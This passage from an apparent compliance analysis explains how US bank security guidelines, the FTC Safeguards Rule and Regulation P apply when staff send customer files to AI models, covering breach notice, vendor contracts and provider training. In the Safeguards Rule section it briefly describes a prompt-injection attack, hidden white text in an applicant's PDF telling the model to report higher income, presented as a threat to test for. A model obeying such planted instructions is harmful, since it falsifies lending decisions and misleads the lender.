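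5. **Tell customers when warranted.** The bank should promptly investigate how likely misuse is. If misuse has occurred or is "reasonably possible", it should notify the affected customers as soon as it can. A law enforcement agency can ask in writing for a delay.

The customer notice should give a general description of the incident, the type of information involved and what the bank has done about it. It should also include a telephone number and a reminder to watch for identity theft over the next 12 to 24 months.

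If the bank can tell exactly whose data left, it may limit the notice to the people at risk. If it knows only that a group of files was involved, and misuse is reasonably possible, it should notify everyone in the group. When an employee has uploaded a single spreadsheet, the bank can identify the affected customers from the spreadsheet itself. Identifying them is much harder when an employee has pasted fragments of loan files into a personal account for six months, particularly if that employee has been deleting old chats.

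Under the guidance, a bank's contracts should also require service providers to report incidents as soon as possible. The agencies rejected one commenter's proposal for a 24-hour limit because a provider may need time to investigate. An unapproved vendor will usually have no such contract, so it might have no contractual duty to tell the bank if a hacker stole the uploaded file months later.

### Why the 36-hour rule may not apply

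Banks must tell regulators of a serious breach within 36 hours, according to the summary of the rule in *Regulators answered half of banks' data-security asks* (Pape, 2026). Banks have had to follow the rule, which gives "serious" a particular meaning and works in two stages, since May 2022.

The first stage is to determine whether there has been a computer-security incident, meaning an event that actually harms the confidentiality, integrity or availability of an information system or the information in it. Uploading Social Security numbers to an outside company arguably qualifies, since it harms confidentiality. The second stage is to determine whether the incident has materially disrupted or degraded the bank's operations, or is reasonably likely to. The disruption must affect the bank's ability to serve a material portion of its customers, a business line whose failure would cause a material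 loss of revenue, profit or franchise value, or operations whose failure would threaten the country's financial stability.

Community Bank's upload probably fails the second stage, because the company said the incident disrupted neither the bank's operations nor customers' access to their accounts. A leak of most customers' Social Security numbers may therefore not require a report within 36 hours, even though an outage that locks those customers out for a day may require one when no data leaves the bank.

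But the rule also covers expected effects, so a leak could arguably fall under it if the bank expected to shut down a major system or replace thousands of accounts in response. A leak of online banking passwords might force a bank to do either, but a leak of names, Social Security numbers and birth dates normally wouldn't.

The 2005 guidance still calls for the bank to report to its regulator as soon as possible, whether or not the incident disrupted its operations. Unlike a fixed deadline, "as soon as possible" leaves room to argue about whether a bank that called on the fourth day was late.

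### Investors and state authorities

Item 1.05 of Form 8-K requires a public company to disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material, rather than within four days of discovering it. The company may not unreasonably delay that decision. CB Financial Services took two days to decide and filed two business days later, within the deadline.

Information is material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable investor would consider it important. The company filed under Item 1.05 but said it expected no material effect on its finances. Intelligize's *Shadow AI Lands on the SEC's Radar* cites a dataset of 153 cybersecurity-related 8-Ks in which this was the only filing to do both.

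Disclosing the leak was a defensible choice. The company could have argued against it because there was no disruption and it earned $4.3 million in the quarter when the leak came to light. But investors may care about lost trust and possible lawsuits before either affects the accounts, and a community bank depends on local people being willing to leave their money there. The decision was one company's judgement and doesn't bind other companies or the Securities and Exchange Commission, so another bank with a similar leak could decide differently.

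State breach laws generally protect a state's own residents, so a bank has to check where its customers live as well as where it has branches. Definitions of a breach vary by state. In Pennsylvania and West Virginia, a breach requires unauthorized access to and acquisition of the data, plus actual harm or a reasonable belief that harm has happened or will happen. Both states also treat a financial institution that follows the 2005 guidance on customer notice as complying with their breach laws. So for most of Community Bank's customers, the federal test of reasonably possible misuse probably matters most.

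A different law would protect a customer who had moved to New York. Under that law, unauthorized access to data counts as a breach even if the data isn't acquired. However, the firm need not give notice if a person with authorized access disclosed the data inadvertently and the firm reasonably determines that misuse or other harm is unlikely. The firm must keep a written record of that determination for five years. If more than 500 New York residents are affected, it must also send the determination to the state attorney general within ten days.

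Uploading a file to an AI tool may not count as "inadvertent", because the employee meant to send the file, even though they may not have thought of it as a disclosure. A bank relying on this exception would be taking a risk, since the law's wording fits a misaddressed email much better.

### Is it a breach if the vendor promises to delete the data?

Suppose the vendor is a reputable software company. It confirms that it has the file, agrees not to train on it and promises to delete it. As far as anyone knows, no criminal has seen the data.

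One argument against calling this a breach is that customer notices exist to help people protect themselves from identity theft, and a software company is unlikely to risk its business by stealing identities. Banks send the same kind of data to approved technology suppliers every day, and an unapproved supplier's computers may be just as secure. Frightening thousands of customers over a file that a machine processed and then erased could also make them less likely to read the next notice, which might concern a real theft.

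The opposing argument is that an approved supplier has accepted enforceable duties, while this vendor has only made a promise after the fact. The bank may not be able to enforce that promise if the employee accepted the vendor's terms as a private user. The vendor's staff may be able to read uploads. The application may also run on another company's model, in which case the promise may cover only one of the two companies. Social Security numbers also remain useful to thieves for decades, much longer than passwords do.

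A promise to delete the data doesn't affect whether the bank must tell its regulator, because the unauthorized use happened when the employee uploaded the file and later deletion can't undo it. The promise is relevant to whether customers must be told, since that depends on the likelihood of misuse. But it is only evidence, and its value depends on what the bank can check.

| Fact | Points towards telling customers | Points away |
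|---|---|---|
| Terms of use | A personal account whose terms allow training, staff review or sharing | Business terms that forbid all three |
| Recipients | The application passed the file to companies the bank can't identify | The vendor names every company that received it and each confirms deletion |
| Access logs | The vendor has none, or they show that someone opened the file | Complete logs show that nobody opened it |
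| The employee's account | A shared link, a reused password or copies on a home computer | The bank has examined the account and devices and found no other copies |
| Proof of deletion | An email from customer support | A dated statement from a responsible officer that covers backups and monitoring logs |

In one hypothetical case, an employee signs up for a business trial with a well-known model provider and uploads a customer list. The trial's terms bar training and staff review. The provider produces logs showing that only its automated systems accessed the file, and certifies deletion two days later. The bank could reasonably conclude that misuse is not a realistic possibility, and should record its reasons.

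In the second case, the employee uses a free application for tidying up spreadsheets. Its terms let the developer use uploads to improve the product, and the developer won't say which model the application uses. Someone at the developer replies to the bank's email with "all deleted, no worries", but the bank has little reason to rely on that assurance. Because the file contains Social Security numbers, the bank should tell its customers what happened.

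Community Bank reportedly reached the vendor before the data was used for training, which removes the risk that a future model might repeat it to strangers. That doesn't settle whether anyone at the vendor opened the file, whether other companies received it, or what happened to the backups. The company said in May that it was already making the notifications the law required, which was the right course on the facts it has made public. A bank that loses control of Social Security numbers ought to have evidence to justify withholding notice, and a vendor's goodwill isn't enough.

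### How common unapproved use is

WSGR describes shadow AI as a growing practice, which is plausible, but sound numbers are scarce. Intelligize cites a survey from the first quarter of 2026 by the accounting firm KPMG, in which 44 per cent of leaders named cybersecurity and employee misuse as the hardest AI challenge through 2030. That figure combines two different worries, and it doesn't show how many bank employees upload customer files to AI tools.

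Securities filings are also an unreliable count of shadow AI incidents. Companies use Item 1.05 only for incidents they consider material, private firms don't file at all, and a company can't report an upload it never noticed. One filing out of 153 is therefore consistent with shadow AI being either rare or routine.

A bank can get a better estimate from its own network by checking which AI services employees' computers connect to and how much data they send. WSGR recommends software that detects sensitive data being sent to unapproved tools and blocks it, along with limits on consumer AI sites. Such software is good at detecting Social Security numbers, which follow a fixed pattern, so it might well have caught a file like Community Bank's. But it can't detect an employee photographing a screen with a personal phone.

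WSGR also recommends a written policy that names the approved tools and the data employees may put into them, with training on how to recognise AI features in ordinary office software. The firm expects plaintiffs to ask whether a bank had such a policy, whether it enforced it, and whether the lack of technical controls was itself a failure of reasonable security. An unenforced policy could be evidence that the bank foresaw the risk and did nothing about it.

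## A mortgage lender with a contracted model provider: the FTC Safeguards Rule

Larkfield Home Loans, an invented mortgage lender that is not a bank, holds records on about 40,000 borrowers. Its underwriters used to add up applicants' income by hand from tax returns and bank statements. Now Larkfield's software sends those documents to a language model through a paid API, and the model returns a one-page income summary. Larkfield vetted the provider and signed a business contract before sending anything, so it starts in a much better position than Community Bank did.

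Larkfield follows the Federal Trade Commission's Safeguards Rule, which leaves less to a firm's judgement than the bank guidelines do. A bank has to consider encryption and may decide against it, while Larkfield must encrypt customer information unless that is infeasible. When it rewrote the rule, the FTC (2021) explained that a lender must be able to work out its duties from the rule alone because the FTC can't examine every lender, whereas examiners regularly inspect banks.

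Those duties are in section 314.4 of title 16 of the Code of Federal Regulations, in ten elements lettered (a) to (j).

### What the lender must do itself

Under element (a), Larkfield must put one person, the "Qualified Individual", in charge of its security programme. An outside firm can supply that person, but Larkfield remains responsible for compliance.

In the written risk assessment under element (b), Larkfield has to explain how it ranks threats, how it judges its existing controls, and whether it will reduce or accept each risk. One threat to include is theft of the API key. A less obvious one comes from applicants, who supply the documents. Someone could add an instruction to report a higher income in tiny white text on a PDF bank statement, the same prompt injection technique that EchoLeak used. Larkfield should include this threat because the assessment has to cover the integrity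 of customer information as well as its confidentiality.

The FTC lets a firm accept a risk if a problem is very unlikely, the consequences would be minimal, or prevention would cost far more than it is worth. Larkfield would have difficulty accepting the hidden-text risk on those grounds, because an underwriter can check the model's total against the statement in a few minutes. Larkfield must repeat its risk assessment periodically, on a schedule it sets.

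Element (c) lists eight safeguards, starting with access controls. Larkfield must limit each authorized user to the customer information that person needs for their work. Helen Brandt's bank chose to adopt a similar restriction, but Larkfield is required to have one. The FTC also addressed vendors, writing that larger companies should not give all their employees and service providers access to all customer information. A mortgage file may hold a credit report, a divorce decree and a letter about a medical debt. None of these is necessary for totaling someone's wages, so Larkfield should send the model only the income documents.

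The next safeguard is an inventory of data, staff, devices, systems and facilities. One commenter asked the FTC to limit the inventory to systems directly related to customer information. The FTC refused because a firm that excludes systems at the start may overlook customer data in them. Larkfield's list would include the stored summaries, the provider's logs, and the temporary folder where its software converts PDFs before sending them. Staff could easily forget that folder, and it might hold thousands of tax returns.

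Larkfield must encrypt customer information when sending it over outside networks and when storing it. If either is infeasible, the Qualified Individual can approve an effective alternative.

The firm also needs secure methods for writing its own software and a procedure for evaluating other companies' applications. A vendor can describe how it secured its software, say whether it encrypts transmissions, and supply test results. The FTC doesn't expect the lender to inspect the source code. More sensitive data calls for a closer evaluation, and tax returns are among the most sensitive documents.

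The Safeguards Rule requires multi-factor authentication, which adds a second proof of identity such as a code or a fingerprint, for any individual who accesses a system containing customer information. This probably includes an engineer who logs in to the provider's website to read stored requests, but probably not the automatic requests that Larkfield's software sends to the model, because software isn't an individual.

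The remaining safeguards in element (c) are:

- secure disposal of customer information, normally within two years of its last use in serving the customer
- a procedure for managing changes, which matters because switching to another model can take one line of code and may bring different retention terms
- monitoring and logging of what authorized users do

The FTC expects firms to use these logs to watch current activity and reconstruct past events, so Larkfield should record who submitted which loan file, when, and to which model. The rule doesn't require Larkfield to keep a second copy of the documents for this purpose.

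Element (d) covers testing. Larkfield can monitor its systems continuously, or it can hire testers to attempt a break-in every year and scan for known weaknesses at least every six months. If it chooses the second option, it must also scan after any material change to its operations, and starting to send tax returns to a model company is arguably such a change. A useful extra test would be to submit a fake bank statement containing hidden instructions.

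Element (e) requires staff training to reflect the risks identified in the assessment. The car dealers' trade association told the FTC that general security awareness was enough for most firms, but the FTC kept the requirement. Larkfield's underwriters should learn which documents they may submit and how to check a summary. Its security staff need separate training, and the firm must verify that key members of that staff keep up with new threats.

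Element (g) requires Larkfield to adjust its programme when tests or business changes call for it. Element (h) requires it to have a written plan for responding to incidents that affect customer information in its "control". The FTC chose that word over "possession" after a commenter asked about data in cloud storage. It reasoned that a firm still controls information it has chosen to store in the cloud. By the same reasoning, the plan should cover tax returns in the model provider's logs.

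Finally, element (i) requires the Qualified Individual to report to the board in writing at least once a year. Directors have reason to read it. *California penalizes Academy Mortgage over 2023 data breach* (Lee, 2026) reports that California imposed an $825,000 penalty on a mortgage lender in August 2026 over a 2023 data breach, and that the consent order criticised the directors for poor oversight and missing audits.

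Firms that hold customer information on fewer than 5,000 consumers are exempt from four of these requirements: the written risk assessment, continuous monitoring or scheduled tests, the incident response plan and the board report. They must still assess their risks, test their main controls, encrypt data, oversee vendors and report breaches. Old files count towards the 5,000, and the FTC notes that a firm may dispose of records to get below the limit. A small mortgage broker could therefore send the same kind of tax returns to the model Larkfield uses with much less paperwork.

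### Choosing, binding and checking the provider

Under element (f), Larkfield must take reasonable steps to choose a provider that can protect the data, require appropriate safeguards by contract, and reassess the provider periodically.

The closest known enforcement case is the FTC's *In the Matter of Ascension Data & Analytics, LLC*, a 2020 complaint against a Texas company that analysed mortgages. Ascension hired a vendor called OpticsML to convert scanned mortgage documents into machine-readable text. The documents, including tax returns, contained information about 60,593 consumers. For a year, the vendor left the contents on a cloud server and in a separate storage location, both without passwords. About 52 unauthorized internet addresses, some in Russia and China, connected to them.

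Ascension had a written policy on vetting vendors but, according to the complaint, did nothing to check this vendor's security. Its contracts included a promise to protect nonpublic personal information in line with the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act. The FTC alleged that this clause was inadequate because it named no safeguards and didn't make clear that the vendor had to follow the Safeguards Rule. A model provider's standard terms may contain a similar promise to obey applicable privacy laws, and Larkfield shouldn't rely on that promise alone.

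The company agreed to a settlement that, according to the FTC, included a new security programme, an independent assessment every two years and a yearly certification by a senior executive. No court ruled on the allegations, so the case is evidence of how the agency reads the rule but doesn't bind a judge.

In its compliance guide, the FTC says that contracts must spell out the firm's security expectations and include ways to monitor the provider's work. For tax returns sent to a model, that would reasonably mean terms on:

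- encryption of requests and of any stored copies
- which of the provider's staff may open a stored request, and for what reasons
- how long the provider keeps requests, and whether it may train on them
- the names of subcontractors, with notice before the provider adds another
- a deadline for reporting incidents to Larkfield
- access to audit reports and to the logs of Larkfield's own requests

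A lender of Larkfield's size may not get all of this from a large model company. The FTC acknowledged that firms can have little bargaining power over large providers and may be unable to inspect their systems. Such firms may oversee a provider by reviewing public reports of insecure practices, security failures and changes to the service. The FTC declined to treat a security certificate as enough by itself, though one may be a significant part of the assessment.

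This flexibility helps, but Larkfield would be unwise to do the minimum, because it sends the provider some of its borrowers' most sensitive documents every day. It should at least read the provider's independent audit report and check that the audit covered the API it uses. Model companies also change their products often, so with only a yearly review, new terms could go unnoticed for months. Larkfield could also review the provider whenever it changes models or receives notice of new terms.

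### Encryption while the model reads the text

The provider's machines have to decrypt each tax return before an ordinary model can process it, and the rule allows this. During the 2021 revision, a company called Inpher asked the FTC to require encryption of customer information while it is in use. The FTC declined because it did not believe firms had adopted the technology widely enough to justify requiring it. It also declined to require encryption on internal networks, so the rule does not forbid the provider from moving readable text between machines on its own network.

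It is less clear whether the encryption clause applies to copies that the provider stores. The clause covers information "held or transmitted by you", and "you" means the lender. One could argue that the provider holds its logs on Larkfield's behalf, or that the logs are the provider's own and only the contract governs them. Larkfield can avoid the question by requiring the provider to encrypt the logs. Element (f) requires Larkfield to ask for appropriate safeguards anyway, and plain-text storage was one of the failures in the Ascension case.

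The FTC based its refusal on the state of the market in 2021, so it could decide differently in a later revision. Even before then, if Larkfield concluded in its own risk assessment that the provider's staff posed a serious risk to borrowers' data, it would need some safeguard against them, though not necessarily encryption.

One option is confidential computing, where the provider runs the model on sealed hardware. Larkfield's software could check the machine's signed report before sending each file, which would give Larkfield better evidence than an annual audit letter. This would be especially useful with a large provider that doesn't let customers inspect its systems.

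Sealed hardware could also affect breach reporting. An intruder who copied the machine's memory would get encrypted data, and the rule doesn't require notice for encrypted data unless an unauthorized person also accessed the key. But the encryption must meet current cryptographic standards and protect the keys properly. In 2025, academic researchers extracted secret keys from widely used sealed systems by attaching equipment to the memory. A cloud company employee with access to the building might be able to do the same.

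The provider would remain a service provider, as it would under the bank guidelines, so Larkfield would still have to vet it, sign a proper contract and reassess it. The hardware also doesn't protect a log that the software writes outside the sealed area, or the income summary after it returns to Larkfield.

### The cloud host behind the provider

Many model companies rent at least some of their computers from a cloud host, so Larkfield's borrowers' tax returns may be on the machines of a company Larkfield has never dealt with. The Safeguards Rule has the same "directly" limit as the bank guidelines, so Larkfield probably has no duty under element (f) to vet the host or sign a contract with it.

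Larkfield still has duties that involve the host. Customer information includes records that others handle "on behalf of" the lender, and these can include a copy on a rented server. The inventory and risk assessment should so show where that server is and who runs it. Larkfield must also choose a model company capable of protecting the data, and one that can't explain how it secures its rented machines is a poor choice. In the Ascension case, the vendor had misconfigured its cloud storage, and the FTC held Ascension responsible for failing to vet the vendor.

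If Larkfield buys the model through a cloud platform, the platform serves Larkfield directly and is its service provider. The model's developer may be a subcontractor or may receive no customer information.

A specialist vendor between the lender and the model company could itself be subject to the Safeguards Rule. The FTC treated Ascension, which worked for a related company, as a financial institution partly because data processing was a significant part of its business. A company that reads mortgage files for many lenders might qualify on the same grounds, and the model company it hired would then be its direct service provider. A general-purpose model company is less likely to qualify, since financial work may be a small part of its business.

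### When 600 loan files go to the wrong company

Suppose on 3 March a Larkfield analyst runs a program to summarise 600 current loans, then notices that it sent the loan files to a model company other than Larkfield's contracted provider. Larkfield had tried that company's product a year earlier but never signed a contract with it. The company's model has already processed the files and returned all 600 summaries.

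Under element (j), Larkfield must notify the FTC of a "notification event" that involves at least 500 consumers. The notice is due as soon as possible and no later than 30 days after discovery. A notification event occurs when someone acquires unencrypted customer information without the authorization of the person it concerns.

The files are customer information because each borrower has a current loan with Larkfield. They also count as unencrypted because, although they were encrypted in transit, the company that received them could read them.

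Whether the company "acquired" them is more debatable. In the 2023 notice that created this duty, the Federal Trade Commission distinguished access (the opportunity to view data) from acquisition (actually viewing or reading it). If an outsider had unauthorized access, the rule presumes acquisition unless the lender has reliable evidence that acquisition did not occur or could not reasonably have occurred. The notice gives two examples from the FTC's similar rule on health records. In one, an employee opens a record by mistake and logs off without reading or using it. In the other, a lost laptop is recovered, and a forensic examination shows that nobody opened the files.

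Larkfield should assume that the presumption applies, although the FTC hasn't ruled on whether it does when only a machine has read the files. Larkfield would have a weak argument that it doesn't, because the company's software opened the documents, copied them and produced new records from them, so this is very different from a laptop that was never opened. It would also be odd if a company could take in 600 tax returns and extract every figure without acquiring the returns.

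#### Authorization by the borrower

The definition refers to authorization by the individual, so it doesn't matter whether Larkfield approved the transfer. The test is easy to apply here because the borrowers did not agree to the transfer.

Few borrowers have specifically agreed to let Larkfield's regular model provider read their tax returns. Taken literally, the definition could therefore make every batch of 500 borrowers' files sent to the provider a reportable event, along with ordinary transfers to printers and cloud storage companies. The FTC almost certainly didn't intend that, since it estimated that only about 115 firms a year would have to report, and the rule itself covers how lenders should use service providers. The better reading is that a borrower who applies for a loan accepts the lender's lawful use of contracted suppliers.

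That reading may not protect a lender that deliberately shares data for some other purpose. In 2023, the FTC used the health-records rule against GoodRx, a prescription-discount company, for failing to report that it had shared users' health data with advertising companies. That rule's definition of a breach also depends on the individual's authorization. The agency has since withdrawn a policy on breach warnings by health apps, according to Law360's *FTC Chucks Biden-Era Health App Breach Notification Rule*. It may therefore be less inclined to take such a broad view now, but it hasn't changed the wording of the Safeguards Rule.

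#### Counting people and days

The threshold is a number of consumers, and a loan file often concerns more than one. The Ascension documents covered about 37,000 mortgages and 60,593 consumers, or roughly 1.6 people per mortgage. At that rate, Larkfield's 600 files would cover about 980 people, and even 350 files could pass the threshold. Some of those people might be relatives who appear on a tax return but never sought a loan, and who may not count as consumers.

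If some of the 600 were rejected applicants, Larkfield might try to leave them out, since people like Ben Cole never become customers. It might also try to exclude borrowers whose loans it had sold along with the right to collect payments. But those borrowers are now another firm's customers, and the rule defines customer information as records about a customer "of a financial institution", so they may still count. A lender that reduced its count from 600 to 490 this way would be relying on a fine legal point to avoid filling in a short form.

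The 30 days run from the first day that any employee, officer or agent knows of the event, other than "the person committing the breach". If the analyst's knowledge counts from 3 March, the deadline is 2 April. If the analyst is the person who committed the breach and tells a manager only on 10 March, the deadline may be 9 April. The exception seems to fit a dishonest employee better than an honest one who made a mistake, so Larkfield should use the earlier date. If a model provider acts as the lender's agent, the 30 days might start when the provider learns of a breach, even if the lender doesn't yet know, which is a good reason to put a short reporting deadline in the contract.

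This duty doesn't depend on how likely misuse is. The FTC first proposed a test based on misuse and a threshold of 1,000 consumers. It dropped the misuse test partly because firms could have avoided reporting by underestimating the risk. So the other company's promise to delete the files doesn't excuse Larkfield from telling the FTC, though a similar promise could affect whether a bank has to notify its customers.

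Small changes to the facts would change the answer.

| What happened to the 600 files | Is it a notification event? |
|---|---|
| They went to a model company with no contract, which processed them | Almost certainly |
| That company's system rejected them, and its logs show that it stored and read nothing | Probably not |
| They went to the contracted provider, but in the wrong one of Larkfield's own projects | Probably not, if only staff entitled to see them could open them |
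| They appeared in another customer's account at the contracted provider | Yes, unless reliable evidence shows that nobody there read them |
| Larkfield had encrypted them separately, and the recipient had no key | No |

Larkfield files its notice through an online form. It gives the dates of the breach, if known, the kinds of information involved, the number of people affected and a general description of what happened. The FTC accepts incomplete answers and later updates, so Larkfield should meet the deadline even if its investigation is unfinished. The FTC may publish the notice. A law enforcement official can ask it to delay publication, but Larkfield must still file on time. The rule doesn't require Larkfield to notify the borrowers. State breach laws govern that, and some may apply to breaches affecting fewer than 500 people.

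### What the FTC has said about AI

No known FTC case or guidance applies the Safeguards Rule to prompts. The agency's compliance guide to the rule doesn't mention AI. The Ascension case is the nearest precedent because it involved software reading mortgage documents, but it concerned text recognition and an open server, and it came years before lenders began using language models this way.

The FTC has addressed model companies under its general power to stop unfair and deceptive practices. In January 2024, its staff warned companies that sell access to models that they could break the law by ignoring their promises about customers' data. The FTC might therefore have a case against Larkfield's provider if the provider misused the tax returns, but the warning does little to clarify Larkfield's own duties. The FTC's current leadership has also withdrawn much of the guidance the agency published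 on its business blog under President Biden, according to Privacy Security Academy's *FTC Privacy Enforcement in 2026 and Beyond* (2026).

A more recent FTC document on AI, open for public comment until 31 July 2026, concerns the accuracy of models' answers. Consumer Finance Monitor's *FTC Takes Aim at AI Accuracy* (2026) advises financial firms and their AI vendors to review how they govern adjustments to those answers. This advice could matter to Larkfield if its provider changed how the model summarises income, but it doesn't cover how to protect the documents Larkfield sends.

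The FTC could clarify how the rule applies without changing it. Hunton's *FTC Provides Guidance on Safeguards Rule* describes the agency's published answers to car dealers' common questions about their duties, and the agency could publish similar answers for lenders that use language models. The most useful answers would cover whether processing by a model counts as acquisition and whether a contracted provider needs any authorization from the borrower.

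## Whether a provider may reuse or train on prompts: Regulation P

Larkfield's contract should specify whether the model provider may train on borrowers' tax returns, but Regulation P, the GLBA privacy rule, limits what Larkfield can agree to. The rule restricts when a lender may disclose nonpublic personal information (NPI) and what the recipient may do with it. It applies to non-bank lenders as well as banks. Brokers and investment advisers follow a parallel rule from the Securities and Exchange Commission.

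On Monday, Ana Ruiz's loan officer pastes her payment history and the note about her lost job into the bank's business account with a model provider and asks why she missed her March payment. On Tuesday the bank's system is down, so the officer asks the same question through a personal account with the same provider. The provider has very different rights over the two copies, even if the text and the model are identical.

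### What each account lets the provider do

Under OpenAI's standard business contract, the company "will not use Customer Content to develop or improve the Services" unless the customer explicitly agrees. It may use prompts and answers only as necessary to provide the service, comply with the law, enforce its policies and prevent abuse. This wording comes from the May 2025 version, and ConductAtlas, a site that tracks companies' terms, still listed the same clause in July 2026. Under Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, "Anthropic may not train models on Customer Content from Services."

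The companies have more freedom to use data from personal accounts. OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026) allow it to use content to "provide, maintain, develop, and improve our Services", though users can opt out of training. Anthropic can train on personal chats if the user's settings allow it. According to Anthropic's *How do you use personal data in model training?*, it can also use chats flagged for safety review to train models for its safeguards team.

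The rules on human review differ too. OpenAI allows authorised staff and contractors to read personal chats for four reasons, including "to improve model performance (unless you have opted out)". It asks people not to enter "sensitive information that you would not want reviewed or used", which fairly describes Ruiz's file.

| Use | Business account | Personal account |
|---|---|---|
| Training general models | Both companies: no, unless the customer opts in | OpenAI: yes, unless the user opts out. Anthropic: depends on the user's settings |
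| Improving products | OpenAI: only with the customer's explicit agreement. Anthropic: may use feedback | Both companies: yes, within the limits on training above |
| Human review | OpenAI: under conditions that vary by product. Anthropic: may carry out safety reviews on its most capable models, automated by default | OpenAI: for abuse, support, legal matters and model improvement. Anthropic: may review flagged chats |

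The officer also breaks the terms for personal accounts. OpenAI's terms require users to promise that they have every permission needed to submit their text, and the officer can't truthfully promise that about a borrower's file. The terms also bar users from using answers about a person to make credit decisions.

A business customer can opt in to training unintentionally. According to the business version of Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?*, the company may train on chats when a user sends feedback, for example by clicking the thumbs-up or thumbs-down button. An officer who clicks thumbs-down because a summary of Ruiz's file has the wrong payment dates may therefore have permitted training on that file. Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms* also describe a "Development Partner Mode", which permits training on whatever the customer submits. A bank should keep that setting off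 and tell staff to report bad answers to the bank instead of the provider.

### When the bank may send the data at all

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's (CFPB) Regulation P defines a "nonaffiliated third party" as almost anyone outside the bank's corporate group (eCFR, *Privacy of Consumer Financial Information (Regulation P)*, 2011). That includes a model provider, so sending Ruiz's payment history to one is a disclosure.

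Normally the bank must first give the consumer a privacy notice and an opt-out notice, then allow a reasonable time to opt out. The regulation gives 30 days as an example. If the consumer opts out, the bank may not disclose the information. Rejected applicants such as Ben Cole have the same right.

Banks would find it hard to run an assistant on those terms, because they would have to keep the data of everyone who objected out of their prompts. They rely on three sets of exceptions instead.

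**Service providers (section 1016.13).** A bank can share a consumer's information with a company that performs services for it without offering an opt-out. CFPB's *Exception to opt out requirements for service providers and joint marketing* requires the bank to have given the consumer its initial privacy notice and to have a contract that forbids the company to use or disclose the information except to carry out the purposes for which the bank disclosed it. The notice doesn't have to name the company. The government's model form puts most such sharing under "everyday business purposes".

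**Transactions and account servicing (section 1016.14).** This exception covers disclosures necessary for a transaction the consumer requested and disclosures made in connection with servicing the consumer's account. eCFR's *Exceptions to notice and opt out requirements for processing and servicing transactions* defines "necessary" broadly to include any "usual, appropriate or acceptable method" of carrying out the transaction or maintaining the account.

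Section 1016.15 lists other purposes for disclosure, including preventing fraud, protecting the security of the bank's records, resolving a consumer's inquiry and complying with the law. The consumer can also consent to a disclosure and later withdraw that consent.

The second and third sets of exceptions don't require a contract. The Federal Reserve's *Frequently Asked Questions About Regulation P* (2001), a set of staff answers that remains valid until the CFPB replaces it, confirms that a bank can rely on these exceptions alone even when the service-provider exception also fits. However, the security guidelines for banks still require a contract with every service provider.

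### Monday's prompt and Tuesday's

The officer's question on Monday was about servicing a loan, so it fits section 1016.14. A prompt asking whether a payment looks fraudulent would fit section 1016.15. But colleagues may use the same assistant to pick customers for a credit card promotion, and marketing the bank's own products generally needs the service-provider exception in section 1016.13. Staff won't sort prompts by legal exception before sending them, so the bank should give its customers the initial notice and sign a contract that meets section 1016.13 for all prompts.

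The providers' standard terms come close to meeting Regulation P's limit on reuse, largely because they ban training on prompts. However, OpenAI's contract lets it use prompts to enforce its own policies, which is not why a bank sends it a loan file. The bank could fix this by having the contract describe abuse checks as part of the service it is buying and limit who may read what.

The service-provider exception doesn't cover Tuesday's prompt, because the bank has no contract covering the personal account. Whether section 1016.14 covers it is a closer question, because that exception requires no contract and the officer was still servicing Ruiz's loan. The bank could point out that the "appropriate or acceptable" test appears in the definition of "necessary", while the exception separately covers disclosures "in connection with" servicing an account.

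This argument is clever, but a bank would be unwise to rely on it. A regulator could reply that the exception covers ordinary account servicing, which does not include pasting a loan file into a service that may train on it. The argument also does not address the missing security contract. If the bank had forbidden personal accounts, it might instead argue that the officer, not the bank, made the disclosure. It would then have to explain why its controls let the officer do it, much as Community Bank had to investigate its employee's upload.

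### What the provider may do with it afterwards

CFPB's *Limits on redisclosure and reuse of information* is the part of Regulation P that matters most for training. A company that receives NPI under an exception in section 1016.14 or 1016.15 may use it only in the ordinary course of business for the activity that exception covers. The limit applies to recipients that aren't financial firms, including model companies. In the regulation's example, a firm that receives a customer list to process accounts may disclose it in response to a valid subpoena but may not use it for its own marketing.

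This limit on use doesn't cover data sent under the service-provider exception alone. Regulation P restricts whom the provider may pass that data to, but the bank's contract has to restrict what the provider does with it. This matters if the provider misuses the data, because the contract may also limit how much the bank can recover. Anthropic's commercial terms generally cap each side's liability at the fees the customer paid over the previous 12 months. OpenAI's contract has a similar cap, with an exception for gross negligence and wilful misconduct. For a bank with a small account, the cap could be far below the cost of handling complaints from thousands of borrowers.

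A recipient may use customer data much more widely, for its own purposes, if the bank gives customers notice and a chance to opt out, and discloses data only about those who don't object. The Federal Reserve's staff give the example of a plumbing company that receives a lender's customer information and uses it for marketing. By the same reasoning, a model company could train on the loan files of customers who received proper notices and didn't opt out.

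Letting the model company train on the prompts would still be a bad idea. The plumbing company may pass the information on only where the lender itself could, and the staff expect it to have a way of honouring later opt-outs. A model company can't remove a customer from a trained model the way a plumbing company can delete a name from a list, and if the model's output revealed Ruiz's job loss to a stranger, that would be a further disclosure. The bank would also have to tell its customers that it planned to give their loan files to an AI company for the company's own use, which few banks would want to do.

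### Testing four further uses

**General model training** goes beyond the purpose for which the provider received Ruiz's file in Monday's case, which was to help the bank service her loan. A future model for all the provider's customers is unrelated to that loan, even if the bank later benefits from a better product. The bank can't fix this by opting in to training, because its agreement isn't Ruiz's consent.

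Training a model solely for the bank, by contrast, could well count as a service to the bank, particularly under a contract that meets section 1016.13. Anthropic's terms allow a customer to fine-tune a model for its own use, which means training it further on the customer's own examples. A bank might use past servicing notes to make its assistant better at summarising missed payments, but the model might then repeat past borrowers' details to the bank's staff.

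**Safety classifiers** are programs that screen prompts and answers for signs of misuse. Running one on a prompt while answering it seems to stay within the purpose for which the bank shared the data. The bank wants a service that blocks attacks such as hidden instructions in an email, and protecting its records is one of the purposes listed in Regulation P. Using the bank's prompts to train the next classifier is harder to defend, since that mainly serves the provider and its other customers. Anthropic's business terms appear to rule this out by default, because their ban on training covers "models" without an exception for safety models.

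Classifier results can outlast the prompt. Anthropic keeps them even under zero data retention agreements. A result reveals little about Ruiz if it records only that a request from the bank looked suspicious, but it would be much more of a problem if it named her.

**Abuse review** by a person is the hardest of the four. The reviewer is looking for misuse of the model, which isn't why the bank sent the file. A provider might cite section 1016.15, which covers preventing fraud, "claims, or other liability" without specifying whose liability. But the reuse limit still restricts the provider to the activity for which it received the data.

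The facts of the review probably matter more than its label. If someone stole the bank's API key, the bank would want the provider to investigate, and reading a few prompts might be the only way to do it. A review triggered by a false alarm is harder to justify. A bank's fraud analysts regularly paste in scam messages and descriptions of how a customer lost money, so a classifier might wrongly flag their work as an attempt to write a scam, and the provider's staff could end up reading a fraud victim's file.

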